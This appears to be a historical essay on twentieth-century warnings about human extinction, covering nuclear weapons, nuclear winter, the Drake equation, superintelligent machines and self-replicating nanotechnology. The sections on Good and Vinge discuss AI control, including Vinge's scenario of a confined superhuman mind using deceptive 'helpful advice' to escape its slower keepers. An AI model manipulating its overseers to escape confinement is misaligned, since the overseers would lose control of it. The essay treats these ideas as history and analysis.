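After Hiroshima the scientists could talk openly, and many did. Szilard lobbied in Washington for civilian control of atomic energy. Rabinowitch helped start the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago in 1945 and edited it for many years. He wanted to frighten people into being rational, because he thought they would accept international control once they understood what would happen without it. He hoped a vivid description would teach them the lesson that Wells had expected them to learn from a catastrophe.

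In 1947 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists began to print the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global destruction. The clock started at seven minutes to midnight. Beard and Torres report that it moved to two minutes in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen bombs, and back to 17 minutes in 1991, at the end of the Cold War. In January 2026 the magazine's experts announced in *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) that they had set it at 85 seconds, the closest it has ever been. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) lists expiring nuclear treaties, climate change and AI among the reasons.

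The Doomsday Clock is a way to get attention and does not measure anything. The experts who set it have no formula for converting a treaty or a missile into seconds, and they now count dangers that it did not cover in 1947. Midnight also stands for several outcomes, from the ruin of civilisation to the death of everyone, so a setting of 85 seconds to midnight does not show which outcome the experts fear or how likely they think it is.

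#### Fallout and the cobalt bomb

By then scientists considered radioactive dust a more plausible way for technology to kill off humanity than burning air. The dust can travel beyond the range of an explosion. The classified report *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines 1947) gave Los Alamos estimates of how many atomic bombs it would take to pollute the air. Teller discussed the subject in public, and Time magazine reported his forecast that future bombs might be a thousand times as powerful, and that radioactive products carried on the high westerly winds might be a better weapon than the blast.

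In February 1950, a month after President Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, Szilard described in a radio discussion a hydrogen bomb designed to produce as much lasting radioactivity as possible. A shell of ordinary cobalt would do this, because cobalt absorbs neutrons and becomes a radioactive form that loses half its strength in about five years. The dust would still be radioactive after it had spread around the world and settled, and most people could not stay in a shelter long enough for it to decay.

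Szilard wanted to warn listeners that the hydrogen bomb could make it possible to kill everyone on purpose, which nobody could have said of the bombs dropped on Japan. He was not recommending the weapon. His argument is weakest in assuming that the dust would spread evenly. Wind and rain would leave more of it in some places than others, and a few survivors in the right place would be enough to prevent extinction. It is also hard to see who would want to use such a bomb, although a government might build one as a threat and then lose control of it.

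#### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll dropped fallout on a Japanese fishing boat, and a specialist subject became world news. Bertrand Russell, who had warned in *Icarus* thirty years earlier about power without kindliness, drafted a statement for scientists from both sides of the Cold War to sign. Einstein signed it shortly before he died, and Russell released it in London in July 1955. Another signatory was Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for showing that radiation causes genetic mutations.

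In the passage that Beard and Torres quote, the signatories wrote that the best authorities agreed a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". Most people would die slowly, from disease. The authorities agreed only that extinction was possible, and the signatories gave no calculation and admitted that nobody knew how far the deadly particles would spread. They argued that with stakes this high, the possibility was reason enough to act.

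The Russell–Einstein Manifesto proposed a much larger remedy than the Franck committee had. Its signatories welcomed an agreement to give up nuclear weapons as a first step, but they expected both sides to start building bombs again once a war broke out. They therefore urged governments to renounce war itself. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from rival countries have met since 1957 to discuss arms control.

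### Von Neumann's doubts about a cure

The mathematician John von Neumann published "Can We Survive Technology?" in *Fortune* in June 1955, a month before the manifesto. He had helped design the atomic bomb, had supported the hydrogen bomb, and sat on the commission that ran the American nuclear programme. He also thought the danger was grave. He argued that people in earlier centuries had relieved the pressures of new technology by expanding into more territory, but that weapons and industries now reached across the whole Earth, leaving nowhere to expand.

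John von Neumann did not think that any single measure could remove the dangers of new technology, because useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to ban one kind and keep the other. He also expected people to learn to alter the climate, which would entangle the interests of all countries even more thoroughly than the threat of nuclear war. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote. He thought people could only rely on patience, flexibility and good day-to-day judgement.

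This challenges everyone who had proposed a single solution, including Korzybski, who proposed a science of human engineering, and Russell, who proposed abolishing war. It challenges the Franck committee less, because the committee proposed controlling uranium, which inspectors can look for, rather than knowledge in general.

Von Neumann's alternative requires good judgement to succeed every time. If the chance of a catastrophic failure is only 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. To make his approach safe in the long run, people would have to keep lowering the yearly risk, and he did not explain how.

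### Did the warnings work?

The warnings failed to achieve their immediate aims. The Franck committee did not prevent the bombing of Japan, the plan for international control collapsed at the United Nations, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, about when the committee had expected other countries to catch up. Sixty years after the Franck report, Vaynman (2005) of the Carnegie Endowment judged that the committee's questions about controlling nuclear material and restraining the arms race were still unanswered.

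Fear may even have strengthened the case for building more bombs. In *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), a study of American culture in the first years after Hiroshima, the historian Paul Boyer argued that the scientists had stirred up a fear they could not direct. Once hopes of international control had faded, frightened people could just as easily conclude that their country needed more bombs. The scientists had reasoned in a similar way in the 1939 letter, which used fear of a German bomb to argue for an American one.

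Lawrence Wittner reached a more favourable verdict in his history *The Struggle Against the Bomb*. He searched government records and found officials who worried about public opposition to nuclear weapons and adjusted their policies because of it. Scientists did much to inform the protests about fallout that preceded the 1963 treaty ending American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere. Inspectors now keep account of uranium and plutonium in most countries, much as the Franck committee had suggested, although others proposed similar schemes at the time.

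No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Wittner's evidence makes it plausible that public fear helped prevent this, but fear of retaliation probably helped too, and luck may have played a part. Szilard came to rely less on frightening everyone. In 1962 he founded the organisation that became the Council for a Livable World, which asked supporters to give part of their income to US Senate candidates who favoured arms control.

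## Long-lived civilisations and ultraintelligent machines, 1961–1993

In November 1961 a small group of scientists met at the National Radio Astronomy Observatory in Green Bank, West Virginia, to discuss intelligent life on other worlds. They wanted to estimate how many civilisations in the Galaxy might be sending radio signals. The answer depended heavily on how long such civilisations last, so the group faced much the same question as von Neumann, who had asked whether people could survive their own inventions.

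### The lifetime of a civilisation

The astronomer Frank Drake wrote the estimate as a product, now called the Drake equation:

*N* = *R* × *f*<sub>p</sub> × *n* × *f*<sub>l</sub> × *f*<sub>i</sub> × *f*<sub>c</sub> × *L*

*N* is the number of civilisations that can communicate between the stars at any one time, and *L* is the average number of years for which they can do so. Carl Sagan, who had been at the meeting, gave values for the other factors in his paper *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight* (Sagan, 1963).

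| Factor | Meaning | Sagan's value |
|---|---|---|
| *R* | New stars each year | 10 |
| *f*<sub>p</sub> | Share of stars with planets | 1 |
| *n* | Planets per system that suit life | 1 |
| *f*<sub>l</sub> | Share of those planets where life begins | 1 |
| *f*<sub>i</sub> | Share of those where intelligent, tool-using life evolves | 0.1 |
| *f*<sub>c</sub> | Share of those where an advanced technical civilisation arises | 0.1 |

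Their product is 0.1, or one new civilisation every ten years, so *N* = 0.1 × *L*. The Galaxy holds 10 civilisations if they last 100 years on average, and 100,000 if they last a million.

Sagan admitted that the factors were poorly known, and some of his estimates now look optimistic. He counted Mars as a favourable place for life and thought that life had probably begun at least twice in the solar system, but nobody has yet found life beyond Earth. The absence of signals from other civilisations could therefore mean that life rarely begins, so it is only weak evidence that civilisations destroy themselves.

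The German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner tried to estimate *L* from the ways in which a civilisation might end. In "The Search for Signals from Other Civilizations" (*Science*, December 1961), he gave a 60% chance that a technical civilisation would destroy all higher life on its planet, typically after about 30 years, and a 5% chance that it would destroy all life, after about 100 years. The other 35% would degenerate or lose interest in technology after 10,000 to 30,000 years. He gave no chance of a civilisation lasting indefinitely. The average lifetime came to about 6,500 years, nearly all of it from the 35% that did not destroy themselves.

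These percentages were guesses, since the only case von Hoerner could base them on was the Earth of 1961, where civilisation had not ended. But he put a figure on self-destruction and treated it as the normal fate of a technical species, which the atomic scientists had avoided doing. His argument also reached people who did not read *Science* through Time's *Advice from Space*, which covered his "intricate mathematical logic" and his view that planets suitable for life may be fairly common.

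Sagan found von Hoerner far too pessimistic. He accepted the "sober possibility" that *L* for Earth would be only a few decades, but described two extremes. Either a civilisation destroys itself within about a century of learning to communicate across space, or it learns to live with itself and may then last for more than 100 million years. He thought it reasonable that at least a few per cent would learn to live with themselves, and he settled on an average lifetime of 10 million years, which gives a million civilisations.

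That average is a poor guide to the prospects of any one species. Suppose that 95 civilisations in every 100 die after a century and the other five last 200 million years. The average is then about 10 million years and the Galaxy holds a million civilisations, although each new one has only a 1 in 20 chance of surviving its first century. Nearly every civilisation that an astronomer could detect would be one of the survivors, because the others would last only a century.

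Sagan's optimism, like von Neumann's trust in good judgement, is justified only if the yearly risk falls. If the risk stayed constant, it would have to be one in a million a year for a civilisation to last a million years on average. Sagan thought that a civilisation that survived its first 100 years would be unlikely to destroy itself afterwards. He explained how it might cope with earthquakes and the death of its sun, but in estimating *L* he did not consider that it might invent something worse than the weapons it had already survived.

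Sagan later called the dangerous period "technological adolescence", a phrase that AI developers have recently taken up. In "The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence" (1978), he argued that a single message from space would show that a species can survive this period, since the senders had done so. On this view, a species is in a race to become mature enough to handle its powers before it uses them on itself, and if it wins, it has an enormous future. Sagan also suggested that some worlds might be lucky enough to form a planetary government before anyone invented weapons of mass destruction.

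According to Sagan's 1963 paper, von Hoerner expected ways of avoiding self-destruction to be one of the main subjects of the first messages between civilisations. But Sagan calculated that even with a million civilisations in the Galaxy, sending a question to the nearest one and receiving a reply would take almost 1,600 years. Advice could therefore reach Earth in time only if another civilisation had already sent it.

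In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, von Hoerner (1975) argued that settling other worlds could not solve the crisis of population growth, even with perfect technology. If settlers spread out at the speed of light, the volume of space they reached would grow with the cube of time, and a population that kept doubling would eventually outgrow it, just as Korzybski's doubling series outgrew his series of additions. A colony could still serve as insurance against extinction, because a few thousand people on another planet could keep the species alive without relieving any crowding on Earth.

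### Nuclear winter

In 1983 Sagan helped to publicise nuclear winter, a new account of how humanity's adolescence might end. After a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could block out the sun and bring cold and darkness. The atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks had pointed out in the journal *Ambio* in 1982 that the fires might darken the sky. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan then calculated how much the ground would cool.

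Rain washes ordinary smoke out of the lower air within days or weeks. A very large fire can carry soot above the rain clouds, where it may stay for months or years. The soot absorbs sunlight there, so the upper air warms while the ground cools. The share of direct sunlight that gets through the smoke is *e*<sup>−*τ*</sup>, where *τ*, the optical depth, measures how much smoke is in the way. About 14% of direct sunlight reaches the ground at an optical depth of 2, and only about 2% at 4.

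The five scientists found that a war of several thousand megatons could cut light to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. They also found that if only 100 megatons, roughly 1% of the world's arsenals, exploded over major cities, land temperatures could stay below freezing for months, even in summer. The smaller war worried strategists more, because a country that struck first might freeze itself even if nobody retaliated.

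The simple model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over land, with no winds and no oceans to supply heat. The paper acknowledged that the sea would moderate the cold near coasts.

Sagan chose to publicise the team's findings before the scientific paper appeared. Managers at NASA's Ames Research Center, where several of his colleagues worked, had stopped the team from presenting early results at a conference in late 1982. In April 1983 about a hundred scientists reviewed the work in a closed meeting. Sagan's article in *Parade*, which moved within a few sentences from starvation to possible extinction, came out on 30 October, and a public conference in Washington opened the next day. The paper appeared in *Science* on 23 December, so the public heard the conclusion before most scientists could examine the calculation. Sagan also wrote for policy-makers in *Foreign Affairs*,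 where he urged the superpowers to reduce their arsenals below the level that could set off the effect. He thought the stakes were too high to wait for proof, because only a nuclear war could fully test the theory.

The possibility of extinction mentioned in *Parade* came from a companion paper by biologists, who said only that they could not exclude it. The case for even that claim weakened in 1986, when Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, published "Nuclear Winter Reappraised", also in *Foreign Affairs*. Their three-dimensional model included winds, seasons, heat from the oceans and rain that removed some of the smoke. In summer, it produced average cooling of somewhat more than 10 °C over land in the northern middle latitudes, which some people called a nuclear autumn. They judged the chance of the original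 "global apocalyptic conclusions" to be vanishingly low, but still expected a war to ruin harvests far from the fighting.

Sagan's credibility suffered again in 1991, when he warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt farming in South Asia. The smoke stayed too low for that, and he later listed the warning among his mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World*. The early publicity about nuclear winter had made it harder for him to treat a revised result as an ordinary scientific correction, but it also had some influence on politics. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the American and Soviet models of nuclear winter had strongly motivated him to act against the arms race, although he also had economic reasons.

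Later models revived part of the original claim. Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov calculated in 2007 that 150 million tonnes of smoke would cool the world by an average of 7 to 8 °C for several years, and that about 4 °C of cooling would remain after a decade. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia. That would be by far the worst disaster in history, but billions of people would survive, including many in the southern hemisphere.

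Researchers now disagree mainly about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that far less soot rose that high than Robock and others had assumed. A 2025 report by the US National Academies found large uncertainties at each step, from how much of a city would burn to how crops would respond, and called for more research. The same year, the United Nations appointed an independent panel to study the effects of nuclear war, and its report is due in 2027. On current evidence, nuclear winter could plausibly cause famine on a vast scale, but nobody has shown that it would kill everyone.

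### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Sagan hoped that an older civilisation might show people how to survive, while I. J. Good thought that people could build a superior intelligence themselves. Good had some reason to trust machines with such a task, having worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where early electronic computers helped break German codes during the Second World War.

Turing had already expected machines to overtake people. In 1951 he wrote that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places near the start of a timeline of such ideas. Good added a mechanism, which he later called the intelligence explosion. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity would be a better designer than any person. It could then design a machine better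 than itself, which could do the same again.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he explained how close this might be. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors were human for only about a million of those years. Good inferred that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times as much, and one with a baby Newton's would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could teach this last machine how it worked and ask it to design a larger, more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

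Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument shows only that each machine could improve on the last, not by how much. If the first redesign adds 10 units of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20. An explosion requires improvements that don't shrink too quickly, and Good had no way to measure whether they would. He allowed that machines might reach a ceiling, in which case he put his main hope in specially bred human geniuses, but he thought it more likely than not that no ceiling existed.

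#### What the machine was supposed to prevent

Good opens his next paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, without saying what would otherwise kill everyone. Most of the paper is about memory, meaning and networks of nerve cells. The documentary film-maker James Barrat suggests in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on AI, that Good had in mind the nuclear arms race, pollution and war.

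The dates support the first of these. In a note reproduced on a blog, flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, Good traced the paper to talks he gave in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, and in January 1963. Much later, he described the opening sentence as his words "during the Cold War".

The 1962 essay suggests how the machine might help. Good wanted the world eventually to have only one such "oracle", controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, the machines could meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and would "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He called this a possible route to world government. Wells had relied on a world war to bring it about, and Einstein on agreement between states, whereas Good expected the machines to arrange it.

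The weakest step in Good's argument is the idea that the rival machines would merge. A government that had spent a fortune on a machine to outthink its enemy would have strong reasons to design it not to merge with the enemy's machine. If the two merged anyway, they would already have escaped their builders' control. Good knew that control mattered. He famously described the machine as the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that many writers leave out. Because people would rely on the machine itself to explain how to control it, they would have to trust it before they knew whether it was trustworthy.

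#### From survival to extinction

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good an award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. He recalled the opening sentence of his paper and added that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and wrote that he "thinks we are lemmings".

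Good hardly made this warning public. Neither he nor anyone else read the biography aloud at the ceremony. According to Barrat, probably only Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton, knew it existed, and she gave Barrat a copy after Good died in 2009. Good was 82 when he wrote it, and he left no explanation of why he did not do more with it. By the time Barrat's book appeared in 2013, other people had been giving the same warning for years.

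Good later reversed his conclusion, and an article in the New Statesman (2023) says he "radically altered his stance", but he had recognised the danger from the beginning. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a 1959 report quoted on the quotations page *Irving John Good*, he wrote that the explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race". He added that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

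His view of competition between countries changed. In 1962 he thought that rival machines would merge and bring peace, but by 1998 he thought that rivalry would keep everyone building until they lost control. He had not discovered a new danger in the machines, and the note contains no new technical argument. He had stopped believing that governments would leave time to make the machines safe, so his earlier reason for building them early now made him fear that someone would.

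### Vinge's novel and his essay

Vernor Vinge first wrote about the singularity in print in January 1983, in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, he put the difference between extinction and transcension into a detective story.

The characters have travelled into the future inside fields that stop time. When they come out, they find that everyone else vanished from the Earth in the twenty-third century. The few hundred people left argue about what happened. One is convinced that aliens exterminated humanity. Another, who left shortly before the end, remembers inventions arriving faster and faster, and suspects that people became something greater and moved on, which would also explain the empty planet.

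The novel therefore raises a difficulty for anyone who hopes that transcension will save humanity. The best outcome and the worst may look the same to the people left behind. In either case, a few hundred survivors would have to avoid killing one another and have enough children to keep the species going. In the book, a murder among them nearly ruins the attempt.

Vinge presented the idea as nonfiction in March 1993, when he gave *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. To avoid the vagueness of earlier AI predictions, he added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), a version of the essay for general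 readers, appeared that year in *Whole Earth Review*, with a note from a guest editor who had felt haunted by the idea since reading the novel.

Vinge based these dates largely on the steady improvement in computer hardware. At a 1992 workshop he cited, most participants thought that machines were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain. Some thought that the largest computers already had at least a thousandth of that power. Others suspected that single nerve cells do far more computing than usually supposed, which might leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge accepted that in that case there might never be a singularity. He expected hardware improvement would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex machines. Individual processors did stop getting much faster in the middle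 of that decade, but engineers kept raising total computing power by running many of them in parallel.

#### Why he thought nobody could prevent it

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. His argument about competition does not support so strong a claim. Competition explains why one country would hesitate to stop alone, but frightened governments might still be able to stop together, especially if the work needed large, expensive computers that inspectors could find.

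The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed building such a machine and keeping it safely confined. Vinge gave separate reasons why people could not do this. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters. The prisoner could spend years composing "helpful advice" that would also lead to freedom, before the masters had finished a conversation. Vinge considered this only "weak superhumanity", an ordinary mind running quickly, and a mind of a better kind might find a way out that no human could imagine.

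The analogy is strongest if the masters act on the advice. They could instead ask only for answers they can check, such as mathematical proofs, and ignore everything else, but they would lose much of the machine's value. Vinge made a similar objection to the other safeguard he discussed, building rules into the machine's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than an unrestricted version, and that competitors would then prefer the dangerous one. Competition might therefore prevent this safeguard from being used even if it were technically possible, as it might with a ban.

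#### Extinction and worse

Vinge wrote that the Post-Human era could be "pretty bad". He said little about how people might die out, and his account requires neither malice nor a war with the machines. He recalled Drexler's remark that, with sufficiently powerful technology, governments might simply decide they no longer needed citizens.

He was more disturbed by what might happen to minds like ours. The new beings might still use human-level intelligences as components in larger systems. Some components might only process signals. Others might resemble people, but with a devotion to one task that would count today as mental illness. These could be the nearest thing to humans left. Under Bostrom's later definition, this would be an existential disaster even if no one had died, provided it permanently closed off a better future.

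Vinge offered as a possible protection a rule that he remembered from Good but could not trace: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." A superhuman mind might obey it because it could one day meet something greater than itself, though a machine that expected no superior would not have this motive. Vinge liked the rule but admitted it was hard to say what anyone would gain by following it.

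Vinge thought people could not stop the change, so he looked for ways to influence how it began, comparing it to an avalanche that a small push can set off. He favoured strengthening human minds by joining them more closely to computers, which he called intelligence amplification. He proposed mixed teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, better tools for groups working over networks, and research on direct connections to the brain. Computer science departments could start these projects at once, whereas Bernal in 1929 had imagined improved minds as a distant possibility.

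He had hoped that this route would be clearly safer than AI, but concluded that he could not say it was. A reader of his draft had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans also evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be gentler than an enhanced person. This is a reason not to expect wisdom to grow along with intelligence, as Good and many later writers more or less assumed it would.

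Vinge did not urge anyone to hurry towards a singularity, and his 1993 essay does not claim that one would rescue humanity from some other disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young reader of his work, soon built a plan on that idea. Vinge came nearer to that view in a 2007 talk to the Long Now Foundation, "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" He still thought a singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic future, and a return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War was one of the alternatives that worried him most.

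## Self-replicating nanotechnology and Eric Drexler's decision to publish, 1977–2004

The American engineer Eric Drexler, whose proposal to confine a superhuman machine Vinge had rejected, worked mainly on molecular nanotechnology. He began in 1977, as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and came to believe that the technology could end disease and poverty or wipe out life on Earth. It was Drexler's meaning of the word "nanotechnology" that frightened people. The Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi had coined the word in 1974 for very precise machining, according to MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999).

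### From proteins to assemblers

Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, pointed out that living cells already contain programmable machines that build molecules. A ribosome, for example, follows genetic instructions to join amino acids in a set order and so makes a protein. He proposed the following route from such machines to artificial ones:

1. Engineers learn to design proteins that fold into the shapes they want.
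2. These proteins stick together in solution to form machines, as the more than 50 proteins of a ribosome do.
3. The protein machines hold reacting molecules in place and join them where the engineers choose.
4. In this way they build a second generation of machines from tougher materials, able to work without water and at extreme temperatures.

Chemists at the time could not predict how a natural protein would fold. Drexler replied that engineers did not need to, because they could choose proteins that folded predictably. There are about 10<sup>1300</sup> possible proteins with 1,000 amino acids. Even if only one in 10<sup>700</sup> folded predictably, 10<sup>600</sup> would remain. He was right about this step. Biochemists later learned to design new proteins, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for doing so.

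Drexler argued for the later steps by analogy. He wrote that nobody demands proof that someone could make a clock out of zirconium, because brass clocks are similar enough. The argument works best for machines that resemble a ribosome, since a dry machine that builds with diamond has no such model in nature.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler presented the idea to the general public. He described "assemblers", molecular machines that would follow instructions to build almost any stable arrangement of atoms. A single assembler would take far too long to make anything large enough to see, so he proposed that some of them first build copies of themselves.

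### The doubling calculation

Drexler estimated that a self-copying machine of about a billion atoms, handling a million atoms a second, could make a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. In ten hours, the original alone would make 36 copies. If every copy also made copies, the number of machines would double 36 times, reaching 2<sup>36</sup>, or about 69 billion. The masses in this table assume that each machine consists of a billion carbon atoms.

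| Time | Doublings | Machines | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 7 × 10<sup>10</sup> | About 1 milligram |
| 20 hours | 72 | 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | About 90 tonnes |
| 30 hours | 108 | 3 × 10<sup>32</sup> | More than all living things on Earth |
| 40 hours | 144 | 2 × 10<sup>43</sup> | About 75 Earths |

The first 69 billion machines would together weigh only about a milligram, so an outbreak could grow to that size before anyone noticed. The last row is impossible, as Drexler acknowledged. He imagined the machines in a bottle of chemicals, which would run out long before that point.

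Drexler warned that outside the bottle, tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat almost anything might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This "grey goo" would kill the entire human species, because the last survivors would have nothing to eat. Szilard's cobalt dust might miss a few people, but replicators would keep spreading as long as they could find food.

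The arithmetic leaves out several physical limits. The machines need the right chemical elements, a source of energy and access to new material. Once they have used up everything nearby, only those at the edge of the patch can keep copying themselves, and growth slows for the same reason that von Hoerner's settlers could not keep doubling. Replicators carried by a steady wind of 10 metres a second would take about 23 days to reach the other side of the Earth. "A matter of days" therefore seems too fast for an outbreak that starts in one place, although somebody could release the machines in many places at once.

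Replicators would also give off heat. Robert Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, assumed that turning a kilogram of living matter into replicators would release about 100 million joules. He calculated that machines which ate the biosphere slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would take around 20 months. Faster ones would run hotter and be easier to detect. A rough calculation supports him. Living things weigh roughly 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms, so eating all of them would release 10<sup>23</sup> joules. Releasing that energy over three days would produce heat at about three times the rate at which the Earth absorbs energy from the Sun.

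Freitas concluded that watchful authorities could detect every outbreak he examined early enough to respond. He proposed continuous infrared surveillance by satellite and a moratorium on experiments with self-copying hardware. But detecting an outbreak helps only if someone can stop it. A patient attacker could also let the machines spread thinly around the world before they started feeding heavily, and they would give off little heat until then. His calculation makes a sudden accident look less likely to kill everyone, but is much less reassuring about sabotage.

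### Accidents and deliberate use

Grey goo takes up only two paragraphs and a note in Drexler's book, according to Encyclopedia.pub. He thought careful engineers could avoid the accident, for instance by making a replicator depend on a substance that does not occur in nature, so that it would starve if it escaped.

Such precautions would not restrain a government that wanted a weapon. Drexler expected states to use assemblers to build conventional arms in huge numbers, or to release replicators as programmable germs that would attack only chosen victims. He considered deliberate use the harder problem. A state with assemblers and advanced AI could occupy and run a country instead of destroying it with nuclear weapons. It would also need fewer workers and soldiers, which explains the remark about unneeded citizens that Vinge recalled.

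A state that conquered the world in this way might leave most people alive. If nobody could ever overthrow it, the result would still be an existential disaster under Bostrom's definition, though very different from grey goo. Extinction seems more likely if two such states fought each other, a possibility the extropians later debated under the name "nanowar".

### A lead, designs and shields

Drexler wanted responsible powers, by which he mainly meant democracies, to develop assemblers first and keep their lead. The doubling calculation shows why he cared about timing. If two countries' factories double every 1,000 seconds, the country that starts ten hours earlier has 69 billion times as much equipment as the other, until it runs short of materials.

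A lead of that size would be safe only if its holder could be trusted. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), a blog post about growing up with an uncritical faith in technology, billswift thought that the danger rose as anyone came closer to a monopoly. Several competing developers could deter one another, and one of them might be able to fight an outbreak that another had caused. Drexler also considered cooperation between rival powers, which would answer this objection, but then nobody would have much of a lead.

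He also urged engineers to design ahead, using computers to work out devices before anyone had the tools to build them. Defences could then be ready soon after the first assembler worked. Weapon designers can do the same, and their task is easier because a weapon has to exploit only one of the defender's weaknesses.

For research, Drexler suggested sealed laboratories that would let information out but destroy their contents if anyone tried to open them. In the Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter from a 1991 book, he and his co-authors Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit proposed separating experimental devices from approved products. Special-purpose machines would make the approved products cheaply for everyone, so ordinary customers would have no reason to break the safety rules. This might satisfy consumers, but it would not restrain a government that already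 had an unrestricted assembler.

Drexler's last line of defence was the active shield, a system of tiny machines that would patrol the environment and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells attack germs. A shield responding to an outbreak ten hours old would face 69 billion replicators, so it would either have to be almost everywhere already or copy itself to catch up, which would mean releasing the kind of machine people feared. The shield might also attack harmless organisms by mistake, as a faulty immune system does, and somebody would have to decide what it should treat as dangerous.

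### Could governments have banned it?

Drexler did not think a ban would work. Each step towards assemblers was useful for something else, such as new drugs or faster computers, so it was hard to say where research should stop. The work needed no uranium and could go on in ordinary laboratories. Like Vinge after him, he expected a ban to give the lead to whoever ignored it. He also had evidence that the competition was already under way. By 1986 the US Naval Research Laboratory had held two international workshops on molecular electronics, Japan had reportedly begun a multimillion-dollar programme on self-assembling molecular motors and computers, and several large Japanese companies were working on "bio-chips".

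The history of germ warfare gives him some support. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the world's largest biological weapons programme.

But the history of nanotechnology counts against the idea that competition makes a technology arrive quickly. Drexler told a US Senate hearing in 1992 that, with generous funding, major applications within fifteen years would not be surprising. More than thirty years later, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, even though no treaty forbids it. The companies he listed wanted better chips, and they found other ways to make them. He had shown that many people were taking steps toward assemblers, but not that anyone would pay for the remaining steps, which were the difficult and dangerous ones.

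### Why Drexler published

The commenter billswift wrote that Drexler kept the idea of nanotechnology to himself for a time, and wrote *Engines of Creation* only after he saw that work in several fields was leading towards it and that nobody was criticising it realistically. Years later another reader, Eli Tyre, asked for a source on Drexler's motives, and nobody in the thread gave one.

The story therefore seems to rest on hearsay, and it doesn't quite fit the dates. Drexler described the route to assemblers in a leading scientific journal in 1981, five years before the book. If he held anything back until 1986, it was the full account of the dangers. He may have deliberately kept quiet for the four years between his first ideas and the 1981 paper, but a student could easily need that long to work out a new subject.

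Drexler's own words are only indirect evidence of why he published. He ended the abstract of the 1981 paper by noting that the existence of this path had "implications for the present", which suggests that he wanted people to prepare. The book's list of researchers in America and Japan matches billswift's account of several fields converging, but any author would include such a list to show sceptics that the idea was realistic.

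Learning that someone else had already published the idea does not seem to have prompted Drexler to publish. The physicist Richard Feynman had talked in 1959 about arranging atoms one by one. But according to *Apostolic Succession* (Toumey, 2005), Drexler told the anthropologist Chris Toumey by e-mail that he came across a mention of Feynman's talk while looking for references for the 1981 paper, when he was already preparing to publish.

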